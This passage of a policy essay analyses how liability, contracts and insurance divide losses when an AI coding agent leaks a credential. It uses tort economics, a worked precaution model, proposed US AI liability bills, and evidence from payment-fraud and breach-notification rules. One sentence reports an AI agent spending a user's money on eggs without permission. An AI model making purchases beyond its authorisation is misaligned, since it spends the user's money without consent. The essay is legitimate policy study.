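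An insurer that sues this way gets only the rights its policyholder had. If the firm's insurer sued the tool vendor, it would face the same contract terms as the firm, and the $6,000 it might recover would barely cover the cost of suing. Under Coalition's policy, a contract can also remove the insurer's right to sue completely, because the policyholder can waive that right in writing before a loss.

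The client's insurer has a better reason to sue, because the client hired the firm much as CoWorx hired Congruity, and the insurer could claim up to the $50,000 cap in the client's contract with the firm. Firms that run coding agents can therefore expect some claims against them to come from insurers, which have lawyers on hand and no working relationship with the firm to protect.

If the firm's insurer collected $6,000 from the vendor, the firm might want that money to cover part of its own $10,000 retention. Unless the policy says otherwise, many American courts let an insurer keep such money only after the policyholder has recovered its whole loss, but they disagree about whether that loss includes the retention. Under English law, the insurer generally recovers what it paid before the policyholder recovers its retention, so the insurer would keep the $6,000.

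### The standard case with insurance

The table assumes that every insurer pays, that the vendor pays its $6,000, and that insurers keep what they recover. In the last column, the client has its own cyber policy with a $10,000 retention and enough cover for the whole cloud bill. The client's insurer pays $190,000 and recovers $50,000 from the firm.

| Who bears the loss | No insurance | Firm insured | Firm and client insured |
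|---|---|---|---|
| Client | $150,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Client's insurer | | | $140,000 |
| Customers | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firm | $44,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm's insurer | | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Vendor | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The firm's policy protects the firm far more than it protects the client, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes and the contract caps what the firm owes at $50,000. If the contract instead capped liability for data breaches at $150,000, the insurer would pay the client $140,000 and the firm would still pay only $10,000.

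The client's own policy is more valuable to it, but a $25,000 sub-limit on stolen use would leave it with another $35,000 of the cloud bill. The customers still bear their $100,000 in every column, because neither company's insurer will pay them until the law makes one of those companies liable.

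## How the division of costs changes each party's precautions

How the loss from a leak is divided also affects how often leaks happen, because companies spend less on preventing losses that others bear. In the standard case without insurance, the client and its customers bear $250,000 of the $300,000 loss, though neither controlled the agent. The companies that could have stopped the leak bear the other $50,000.

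### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the money people spend on avoiding them. One way to do this is to place each loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned this idea into a test for courts. The Hand test requires a judge to work out whether a precaution was worth its cost, whereas this test only requires the judge to decide which party was best placed to make that judgment and act on it.

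This is easy when one party controls all the useful precautions, but several parties can make a leaked key less likely or less harmful.

| Party | What it can do alone | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | Give the agent narrow, short-lived keys | Change how the agent handles a key |
| Tool vendor | Set safe defaults and check commits for keys | Know how much damage a key could do |
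| Model provider | Train the model not to copy keys into files | Set the tool's permissions |
| Key issuer | Limit spending and revoke exposed keys | Stop the agent from publishing a key |

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report on harm from AI agents, argues that AI developers are often the cheapest cost avoiders because they control the AI's design, training and safety measures, while users lack expertise and control. It gives the example of a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. The argument is convincing for that journalist but less so for a software firm, which decides which keys its agent can access.

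In 1973 the economist John Prather Brown analyzed accidents that both the injurer and the victim could help prevent. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning, from the economist Steven Shavell, to AI agents. When several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on prevention. In the book's example, a human supervisor is exposed to liability for approving an agent's last step, but the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

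### A model with three precautions

The following model uses invented figures. A vendor sells its agent to 1,000 firms like the one in the standard case, each with an expected loss of $6,000 a year. Each firm can spend $1,000 a year on narrow keys, which halve the loss from a leak. The vendor can spend $500,000 a year, or $500 per firm, on an automatic commit check, which halves the chance of a leak. The model provider can spend $2 million a year on better training, which cuts the chance by a tenth. Its model reaches 20,000 firms through various tools, so the training costs $100 per firm.

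| Precautions | Expected loss per firm | Cost of precautions | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Better training | $5,400 | $100 | $5,500 |
| Narrow keys | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Commit check | $3,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| Narrow keys and commit check | $1,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| All three | $1,350 | $1,600 | $2,950 |

If a court had to pick one cheapest cost avoider, it would probably pick the vendor, because the vendor's check gives the lowest total cost of any single precaution. But relying on that check alone costs $550 more per firm than using all three precautions, or $550,000 a year across the vendor's customers.

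The model leaves out the key issuer. A $5,000 spending limit on the client's account would cut the $60,000 bill the thief runs up by $55,000, which is worth another $1,100 a year if no other precautions are in place. But the issuer has little direct financial reason to impose a limit, because the client owes the bill.

#### What the liability caps do

Under the capped contracts, none of the three companies would save enough in liability to justify paying for its precaution. Narrow keys would cut the client's own loss from $200,000 to $100,000, but that still exceeds the firm's $50,000 cap, so the firm would spend $1,000 a year and owe the same amount after a leak. The vendor owes $6,000 per leak, or $120,000 a year across all 1,000 firms. The check would save it $60,000 and cost $500,000. The model provider owes nothing, so better training would not reduce its liability.

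*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies check AI agents too little whenever they bear only part of the harm. The firm bears $44,000 of the $300,000, or about 15%, and the vendor bears 2%. The firm has even less incentive to use narrow keys than a 15% share would give it, because it pays the first $50,000 of the client's loss and narrow keys reduce only the part above that.

In the model, the caps remove one of the main reasons for companies to take precautions. Companies also take precautions to keep their customers and protect their reputations, so the model doesn't predict that they will take none.

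### Four ways to assign the loss

The model gives these results when the caps are gone, everyone can pay, and the companies don't bargain with each other over precautions.

| Rule | Narrow keys | Commit check | Better training | Total per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped contracts, for comparison | No | No | No | $6,000 |
| The vendor pays everything | No | Yes | No | $3,500 |
| The firm pays everything | Yes | No | No | $4,000 |
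| Negligence with comparative fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | $2,950 |
| Fixed split: firm 50%, vendor 40%, provider 10% | No | Yes | No | $3,500 |

If the vendor pays all the costs of a leak, it builds the check, which saves it $3 million a year. But firms then stop limiting their keys, because they would be spending $1,000 to save the vendor money. If firms pay all the costs, they limit their keys, but the vendor has no reason to build the check.

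Under negligence with comparative fault, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts divide the loss if several companies were careless. Suppose the firm and the model provider have taken their precautions and the vendor is deciding whether to build the check, which costs $500. Leaving it out would double the chance of a leak and add $1,350 of expected loss per firm. The vendor would have to pay for that loss because it would be the only careless company, so building the check is cheaper. The same reasoning leads the firm to buy narrow keys and the provider to train its model. Brown found that a negligence rule can make both sides careful in this way if courts set the right standard of care.

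Even when a negligence rule works perfectly, the remaining $1,350 loss falls on the client and its customers because nobody was careless. A firm that takes due care can therefore ignore this loss when it decides how much work to give its agent, and it may use the agent for jobs that aren't worth the risk. Shavell made this point about drivers, who may drive too much if they pay only for accidents they cause carelessly.

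#### Why a fixed split fails

In the model, no fixed split of the loss leads all three companies to take precautions, because the minimum shares they would have to bear add up to 178%. Once the other two precautions are in place, narrow keys cost $1,000 and prevent $1,350 of loss, so the firm gains from buying them only if it bears at least 74% of the loss. By the same calculation, the vendor must bear at least 37% and the model provider at least 67%.

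Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed this as free riding. Each team member pays the full cost of its own effort but shares the benefit with the others. One solution is to make the members pay more in total than the loss. After a leak, for example, each of the three companies could pay the full amount of the loss, with one payment going to the victims and the other two to a public fund.

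This scheme would give companies a strong reason to hide leaks. How well it works also depends on how they feel about risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, noted that such a scheme doesn't generally produce the best effort when team members are risk-averse. A small firm that one leak could bankrupt is likely to be very risk-averse.

### How the rules hold up in practice

#### Insolvency

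Suppose the firm is liable for the whole loss but has only $100,000. It will lose everything whether the leak costs $300,000 or $150,000, so narrow keys are worthless to it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. If no other precautions are in place, narrow keys are worth their cost to the firm only if it has at least $200,000. The commit check would still be worth $1,000 a year to the firm with $100,000, because it makes bankruptcy less likely.

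Insolvency weakens the incentive to take precautions less under a negligence rule. A firm that buys narrow keys avoids negligence liability altogether, so under the same conditions the keys are worth buying if the firm has at least $50,000 to lose.

Full vendor liability works only if the vendor can pay. If a faulty update caused leaks at 100 of its client firms, the losses would be $30 million, five times its annual fee revenue, and most of the victims would probably go unpaid.

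#### Hidden conduct

A negligence rule works only if a court can find out what each company did. After a leak, the key issuer's records may show how much access the key gave, and an expert can test the vendor's check. Training is much harder to judge, because no single leak shows whether a better-trained model would have left the key out. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes a similar problem, in which team members see only their total output and not each other's effort.

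Full vendor liability also works less well when the vendor can't see what the firm does. The vendor would offer a $1,200 discount to firms that use narrow keys, but a firm could take the discount and keep using an administrator's key. Insurers have the same problem. Once a firm has insurance with a $10,000 retention, halving the chance of a leak saves it only $100 a year unless the insurer also lowers the premium. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

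More detailed records of leaks could help. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team with enough separate measures of its output can usually share that output so that everyone makes the right effort. With three companies that each make one decision, its formula requires at least two measures. Leaks provide two in principle: how often they happen and how much each one costs. A court looking at a single leak sees only the cost, so a vendor or insurer with data on thousands of firms is better able to use this result.

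#### Courts' errors

Small mistakes about a precaution's value can change the result. With the other two precautions in place, better training saves $150 per firm and costs $100. If a court thought training would cut the chance of a leak by 6% instead of 10%, it would put the saving at only $90 and excuse the model provider for not doing it. Courts can also demand too much. With all three precautions in place, the $4,000 human review from the Hand test would save only $675. Even if courts called a firm careless for skipping the review, the firm would spend less by skipping it and paying for the occasional leak.

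Courts also have to decide how to divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors first divide fault among an AI system, people and companies, then divide it again without the AI system. In one example, the AI system initially has 15% of the fault and the company deploying it has 40%. If the company absorbed the AI's whole share, its own would rise to 55%, but some of the AI's share may shift to the user or the victim instead. A similar shift could matter in California, where defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy. In the earlier example in which a jury assigned the client 15% of the fault, another 15 points would reduce the client's recovery from $170,000 to $140,000.

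The division of fault matters more in states where it can bar a claim entirely. Haykel counts five jurisdictions, including Virginia and Maryland, where a claimant who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Another 33 states bar claimants whose share of fault is above a threshold. A client exactly 50% at fault could recover half its loss in 23 of those states and nothing in the other ten. Lawyers for vendors and firms therefore have a strong incentive to argue over a few percentage points, and the result may have little to do with which company could have prevented the leak at the lowest cost.

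#### Fewer useful tools

A vendor that had to pay for every leak would need to raise its price by about $3,500 per firm, from $6,000 to $9,500. Some firms would then stop using the agent, which isn't always bad. A firm that values the agent at $7,000 buys it today for $6,000, even though its use of the agent exposes other people to another $6,000 of expected losses.

The higher price does more harm when it is charged to firms whose agents rarely touch a valuable key. Suppose half of the vendor's customers have an expected loss of $1,000 each and the other half $11,000, and the vendor cannot tell them apart. It charges every firm an extra $3,500, though a low-risk firm adds only $1,000 to the vendor's costs, including the check. Low-risk firms may leave as a result, which insurers call adverse selection. If they all leave, the vendor must charge the remaining firms $6,500 more than it does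 now.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examined the same trade-off in a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its AI. In this model, a mandatory safety minimum never reduced total investment in safety, and a strict enough minimum raised it. But strict minimums cut profits, which could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and its main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers.

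### Why the companies might not need a new rule

An economist might object that the liability rule matters less than this comparison suggests, because companies can bargain. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the best precautions whoever is liable at the start. Suppose the firm pays for every leak and already uses narrow keys. The commit check would save it $1,500 a year, so it will pay the vendor the $500 the check costs. Bargaining alone then lowers the total from $4,000 to $3,000.

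The argument is strong for a software feature that vendors can advertise and sell. It also explains why some vendors may add a check even though they owe almost nothing after a leak. But it works only if the buyer bears enough of the loss. Under the capped contracts, the check saves these amounts each year:

| Party | Saving from the check |
|---|---|
| Firm | $440 |
| Vendor, per firm | $60 |
| Client | $1,500 |
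| Client's customers | $1,000 |

The firm and the vendor together save exactly $500, so neither gains anything by agreeing to a check that costs $500. The client would gain, and could require the check in its contract with the firm, but it would have to ask which agent the firm uses, learn what the check does and make sure the firm leaves it switched on. The client's customers are unlikely to have any say.

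Buyers also struggle to judge quality. Popular scanners missed some of the secrets Apiiro found, so a firm can't assume a product labeled "secret scanning" will halve its risk. Buyers who can't tell a good check from a poor one will pay less for both, so a vendor may not recover the cost of building the good one.

Bargaining with the model provider is harder still. In Tsoy's model, the provider chooses how much to spend on safety before it negotiates fees with the businesses that use its AI, and it recovers only part of the value that spending creates. The businesses would collectively benefit if they paid for more safety, but they negotiate separately and don't do so. In the invented example here, better training saves $150 per firm and costs $100. If the provider captured only half the saving, it would earn $75, which is $25 less than the training costs, so it would not do the training.

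Tsoy also found that when businesses bear the cost of accidents, competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. Vendors and firms with liability caps bear only a small part of that cost, so the finding is less reassuring for the client than it might seem.

### Proposals to change the rules

American policymakers agree more about using liability than about who should be liable. Eastland (October 2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks preferred existing liability law to new AI rules. Eastland also found few precedents on who pays when an agent causes harm, or on how careful its maker has to be. Existing law often allows no claim against the vendor for a purely financial loss like the client's.

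#### Liability for AI companies

U.S. Senators Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* would change that most directly by making the developer of an AI system liable for carelessness in its design or warnings, and strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. The Act's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the economic loss rule would no longer protect the vendor or the model provider. Developers also couldn't enforce contract terms that "unreasonably" limit their liability, which could invalidate a cap of 12 months' fees.

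The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its section on who may sue lists only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. So a client that is a company might have no claim under the bill for its $200,000, though its customers could probably claim their $100,000.

The bill would also do little to make firms limit what their keys can access. A company that merely uses an AI system would be liable only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it, and giving an agent a key with broad access is neither. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, however, the firm could have to pay in its place. This would help victims, but it would make even careful firms bear the risk that their vendor can't pay. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues more broadly that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

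Several proposals from 2026 deal with agents or AI harm more generally:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of agents liable for hacking incidents, with criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. It may not help when an agent leaks a key by accident and a human thief does the hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.
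- Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported. The client is a third party of this kind.
- The draft Trump America AI Act would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Of the three, this is the closest to the negligence rule in the model, because it places a duty on each side.

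Haykel suggests making negligence easier to prove. If an agent departed from published best practice and someone was harmed, courts would presume the developer was liable unless it could show otherwise. That would help when the developer's conduct is hidden, especially in training. But it requires clear standards, which Haykel acknowledges the industry still lacks.

#### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a more ambitious system for advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two weaknesses in current law. Claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would address these weaknesses with strict liability, insurance requirements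 that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

No company could pay for a catastrophe, and because of this special case of insolvency, the threat of ordinary damages does too little to prevent one. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts add punitive damages for that risk when an AI system of the kind that could cause a catastrophe causes a smaller harm that the company can afford. It also proposes putting part of these damages into an AI safety fund. Like Holmstrom's solution, this makes the defendant pay more than the victims receive.

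To award the special damages, courts would have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that never happened, which Weil calls a "formidable epistemic challenge" in a commentary for LawAI. This is hardly a problem for an ordinary leaked key, whose $300,000 cost is real and insurable, but the special damages would add little in that case too. Strict liability would matter more. If it applied only to the AI companies, the model suggests that they would improve their products while firms would keep using broad keys. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil also discusses how model creators, application developers and users should share responsibility, with coding agents as one example.

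The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a narrower strict liability bill for states to adopt. It covers only companies that train or control the most advanced models, and only catastrophic harm, so it would not apply to the standard case.

#### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Haykel examines two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would give developers that passed a private audit a defense against claims for injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers that published detailed information about their products from liability for errors, but only when the users were licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Neither fits a leaked key well, because the loss is purely financial and most programmers don't need a license.

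Haykel's main worry about SB 813 is that private auditors need customers and might compete by being lenient. Audits can also become outdated within months, and the riskiest developers could decline to take part. These are strong objections to full immunity, but Haykel also describes a more limited version that would protect a certified developer from claims by its own customers but not by outsiders. The firm would have no claim against the vendor beyond what it had accepted, while the client and its customers could still sue for their losses if the law recognized a claim. Of the safe harbor designs, this one best protects people who never agreed to the risk from bearing the loss.

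*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that the company deploying an agent post a bond, which it would lose if the agent caused verified harm. As long as the agent stayed within its authorized limits, the company would owe no more than the bond. A $50,000 bond would give the firm no more reason to buy narrow keys than its current $50,000 cap does. With no other precautions in place, the bond would have to be at least $200,000 to change that.

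#### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance solves the problem of a firm that can't pay. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that companies providing high-risk agents may need to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. It would make these companies responsible when an agent exceeds its authority or they fail to keep required logs. Account holders would be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings, among other things. The list doesn't mention carelessly giving an agent too much access, which is the firm's main mistake in the standard case.

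Insurance can also make firms more careful if the insurer can check what they do. Suppose a firm with $100,000 must buy cover for the full $300,000 loss, and the premium equals the expected loss. If the insurer can verify that the firm uses narrow keys, it can cut the premium from $6,000 to $3,000, which makes spending $1,000 on the keys worthwhile again. If the insurer can't verify this, the victims are still compensated, but the firm keeps using broad keys because switching wouldn't lower its premium.

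A no-fault fund would pay victims without asking who was careless. Haykel points to the American vaccine injury program, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund could pay the client's customers, who have the weakest position under the contracts and the least ability to investigate a leak. However, there isn't yet enough data on AI agents to set each company's contribution accurately, and companies protected by the fund might take less care. Haykel suggests copying the American oil spill fund, which can pay victims first, then recover the money from whoever was responsible. For leaked keys, the fund would still need a rule for dividing the cost among the firm, the vendor and the model provider.

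## What happened when costs were shifted in payments and cybersecurity

Coding agents are too new for there to be good evidence on whether liability makes them leak less. But banks, shops and payment companies have argued for decades over who pays when a criminal uses someone else's card or password. New rules have shifted those costs several times, and the results give some idea of what might happen with leaked credentials.

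### Disputed cash withdrawals

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, compares how American and British banks treated customers who disputed cash withdrawals on their statements. By the early 1990s, American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove that she was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems could be at fault and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

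Customers could protect their cards and PINs, but only the banks could check their own machines, software and staff. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees might expect its staff to steal cards and PINs about twice every working day. Many of these thieves used a machine near the victim's home, which British banks took as evidence that the customer had been careless. The banks therefore had little reason to look for thieves among their own staff.

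In June 1992, a British minister claimed that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, that estimate rose to one in 34,000. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, a rate at which about one customer in four would have a problem at some point in their lives. False claims under the American rule cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

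Anderson was an expert witness for the customers, and he compared the two countries' rules without giving comparable fraud figures for each. In a 2001 article he wrote that American banks had suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, but the two countries' banks differed in other ways. American banks were not especially careful. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centers had installed the recommended hardware for protecting PINs.

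The comparison is better evidence about what banks learn from complaints than about fraud rates. A bank that can dismiss complaints doesn't need to keep records of them, and without records it can't see what is going wrong. A client whose key has leaked is in a similar position to the British customers because the firm and the tool vendor hold the agent's logs.

### Chip cards in the United States

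A thief who copies a card's magnetic stripe can make a working counterfeit. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each purchase, but only if the bank puts a chip in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss from counterfeits. Since then, the shop has borne it if the card had a chip that the shop couldn't read. If both sides have the technology, or neither does, the bank still bears the loss.

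*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains that the card networks enforce this rule through chargebacks, which take the money back from the shop. Shops and banks adopted chips quickly. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, chips accounted for less than 5% of in-person card transactions in 2015 and nearly 90% in 2022, excluding prepaid cards.

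Fraud fell far less consistently. The Kansas City Fed calculated fraud rates for debit cards on two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and Discover traditionally relied on signatures, while STAR, NYCE and similar networks began with cash machines and relied on PINs.

| Debit card fraud, in cents per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
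| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| All in-person fraud, signature networks | | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| All in-person fraud, PIN networks | | 6.5 | 3.7 |

By 2021, counterfeiting on the signature networks had returned to its original level. One likely reason is that criminals can make cards with deliberately damaged chips, and many terminals will then read the magnetic stripe instead. Fraud with lost and stolen cards also nearly tripled on those networks, which didn't require a PIN and dropped signatures in 2018. In France and Australia, where chip cards usually came with PINs, counterfeiting cost only about 0.1 cents per $100.

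The rule rewarded companies for installing a particular technology, and they did, but it gave them much less reason to close the gaps around the technology. A rule that excused any firm with a secret scanner could fail the same way, because popular scanners miss some keys and firms may ignore the alerts.

#### Did the fraud move online?

Chips don't protect online purchases, so criminals could switch to using stolen card numbers online, and at first they seemed to. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reported that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, more than offsetting the drop.

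However, people were also shopping online more each year. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, measured debit card fraud as a share of remote spending and found no sudden jump after 2015. On the signature networks, the rate rose by about 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the new rule and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it. She suggested that criminals had little need to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American shops and banks already had tools against online fraud. But online fraud rates rose sharply in countries that adopted chips in the 2000s.

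Her figures leave out credit cards, so they don't settle the question. But they show why a rise in the dollar value of online fraud is weak evidence that the chip rule caused the increase.

The rule moved losses from banks to shops. By 2021, shops on the signature networks bore 7.9 cents of in-person debit fraud per $100, compared with 4.3 cents for the banks. Cardholders bore another 2.5 cents. That was a sharp increase, and it surprised the Kansas City Fed because no rule about cardholder liability had changed. Banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers may have become slower to report thefts.

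### Payment scams in Britain

In an "authorized push payment" scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the criminal controls. The sender's bank can question the payment, and the recipient's bank can notice that a criminal is using the account. Before October 2024, a voluntary code covered most large British banks. In 2023, its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most firms outside it refunded far less. The recipient's bank usually paid nothing.

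Since 7 October 2024, the sender's bank has had to refund most individual victims within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the recipient's bank has had to pay half. A bank can keep the first £100 or refuse to pay a customer who wasn't careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule also covers charities and very small businesses.

The regulator commissioned an evaluation of the first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses were about 21% lower than in the last nine months of 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. (The banks' trade association reported a rise in scam claims in 2025, but it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment.)

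The rule applied to all firms at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and instead compared firms by how much the rule could cost them. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that ratio by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest ratios cut theirs by at most 23%. This pattern is consistent with liability making firms more careful, but firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some of these firms may have been catching up on basic controls.

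Interviews strengthen the evidence for a link to liability. One firm outside the old voluntary code said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls, which included new software and the power to hold risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Since 2023 the regulator had also published figures on how well the largest banks prevented scams and refunded victims, but firms said this had little effect on their spending.

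The benefits may not exceed the costs by much. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Scams in which victims sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million a year. Frontier Economics also estimated that the rule would prevent another £18 million a year in scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rule caused the entire rise in scams abroad, its net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The evaluators thought the net effect was probably positive, because scams would likely have increased without the rule.

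Critics of refunds worry that customers will stop being careful. Frontier Economics found no evidence of this, but the finding is weak evidence because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule. Software firms read their contracts more closely than most bank customers do, so they might respond more strongly to a promise that someone else will cover their losses.

The rule helped victims. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026), banks refunded 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Frontier Economics put the share refunded at 65% when scams outside the rule are included, up from 54% before the rule.

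About 69% of these scams begin on online platforms, which don't have to pay any of the refunds. Some of Frontier Economics' interviewees said this made the rule less effective. A rule for leaked keys that left out the tool vendor would have the same weakness, because the vendor sets the agent's defaults.

### Laws that make companies report breaches

In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen, and other states followed over the next few years. These laws don't make a company pay for the theft itself, but notices cost money and often lead to lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study which found that the average company with a breach spent $170,000 on notices and $1.07 million on legal costs.

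Because the states passed their laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti did this in 2011, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

That comparison is stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for chip cards, but it may understate the benefit of notification laws. A notice may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored. A company that has to notify people in one state may also notify everyone else, so states without a law could benefit too. The estimate also can't show whether companies improved their security or customers protected themselves sooner.

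A notice should be more useful when a key leaks than when a Social Security number is stolen, because the owner can revoke a key in minutes but usually has to keep the number.

### Does cyber insurance make companies safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would give discounts to companies with good security, much as fire insurers reward customers for installing sprinklers. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that this approach largely failed and that insurance for AI will probably fail in the same way.

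They start from the premise that companies facing greater liability will buy insurance. Once they have it, their reason to be careful depends largely on whether the insurer charges careful customers less. Schwarcz and Wolff then give four reasons why insurers will struggle to do so:

- **Poor data.** Companies hide many incidents, and attackers change their methods. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many premiums afterward.
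- **Weak checks.** Most insurers rely on questionnaires, which can't show whether a company has set up its security properly. They therefore base premiums mainly on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing.
- **Uncertainty about what works.** Insurers often don't know which precautions a company had in place when it was attacked. The lawyers who run investigations may avoid recording this, for fear that a claimant will use it in court.
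- **Linked losses.** Many companies depend on the same few AI models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims. Insurers respond by limiting or excluding cover.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers will help AI companies limit their liability more than their risk. They would prefer regulators to require companies to report incidents and test their systems, though they accept that insurers can manage risks that are frequent and visible, such as crashes by driverless cars.

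In the standard case, insurance priced this way would give the firm no reason to use narrow keys.

#### The case for insurance

The best counterexample is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried insurers with helping to make it standard. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues more generally that cyber insurers came to require and reward particular precautions, citing earlier work by Wolff.

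Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require such precautions, but doubt that insurers can make sure companies maintain them. Travelers' lawsuit over a policyholder's false answer about multi-factor authentication gives some support to both sides. Travelers asked the right question, but apparently discovered only after the attack that the answer was wrong.

Insurers may also know more about what works than Schwarcz and Wolff suggest. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their later claims. Secure system settings were most strongly linked to fewer incidents, while multi-factor authentication had a much weaker link unless companies used it everywhere. But careful companies tend to take many precautions at once, so the comparison can't prove that any one precaution prevented an attack.

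*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, is more optimistic. It compares AI insurance to the fire insurance that Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI, and Trout consults for it, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

Recent evidence from insurers supports the concern about linked losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to reward customers for using it safely. However, the figure doesn't show how many policies contain an exclusion. As discussed earlier, cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying their cover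 rather than excluding AI.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) shares the concern that lawyers bury the findings of investigations. But it treats this as a reason to improve liability and insurance rather than give up on them. It suggests mandatory disclosure and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously.

#### Leaked keys are easier to insure

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is weaker for leaked keys than for most AI risks. An insurer can search public code for a customer's keys without asking the customer anything, and GitGuardian already counts millions of such leaks. A key that expires in an hour is also almost certainly safer than one that never expires.

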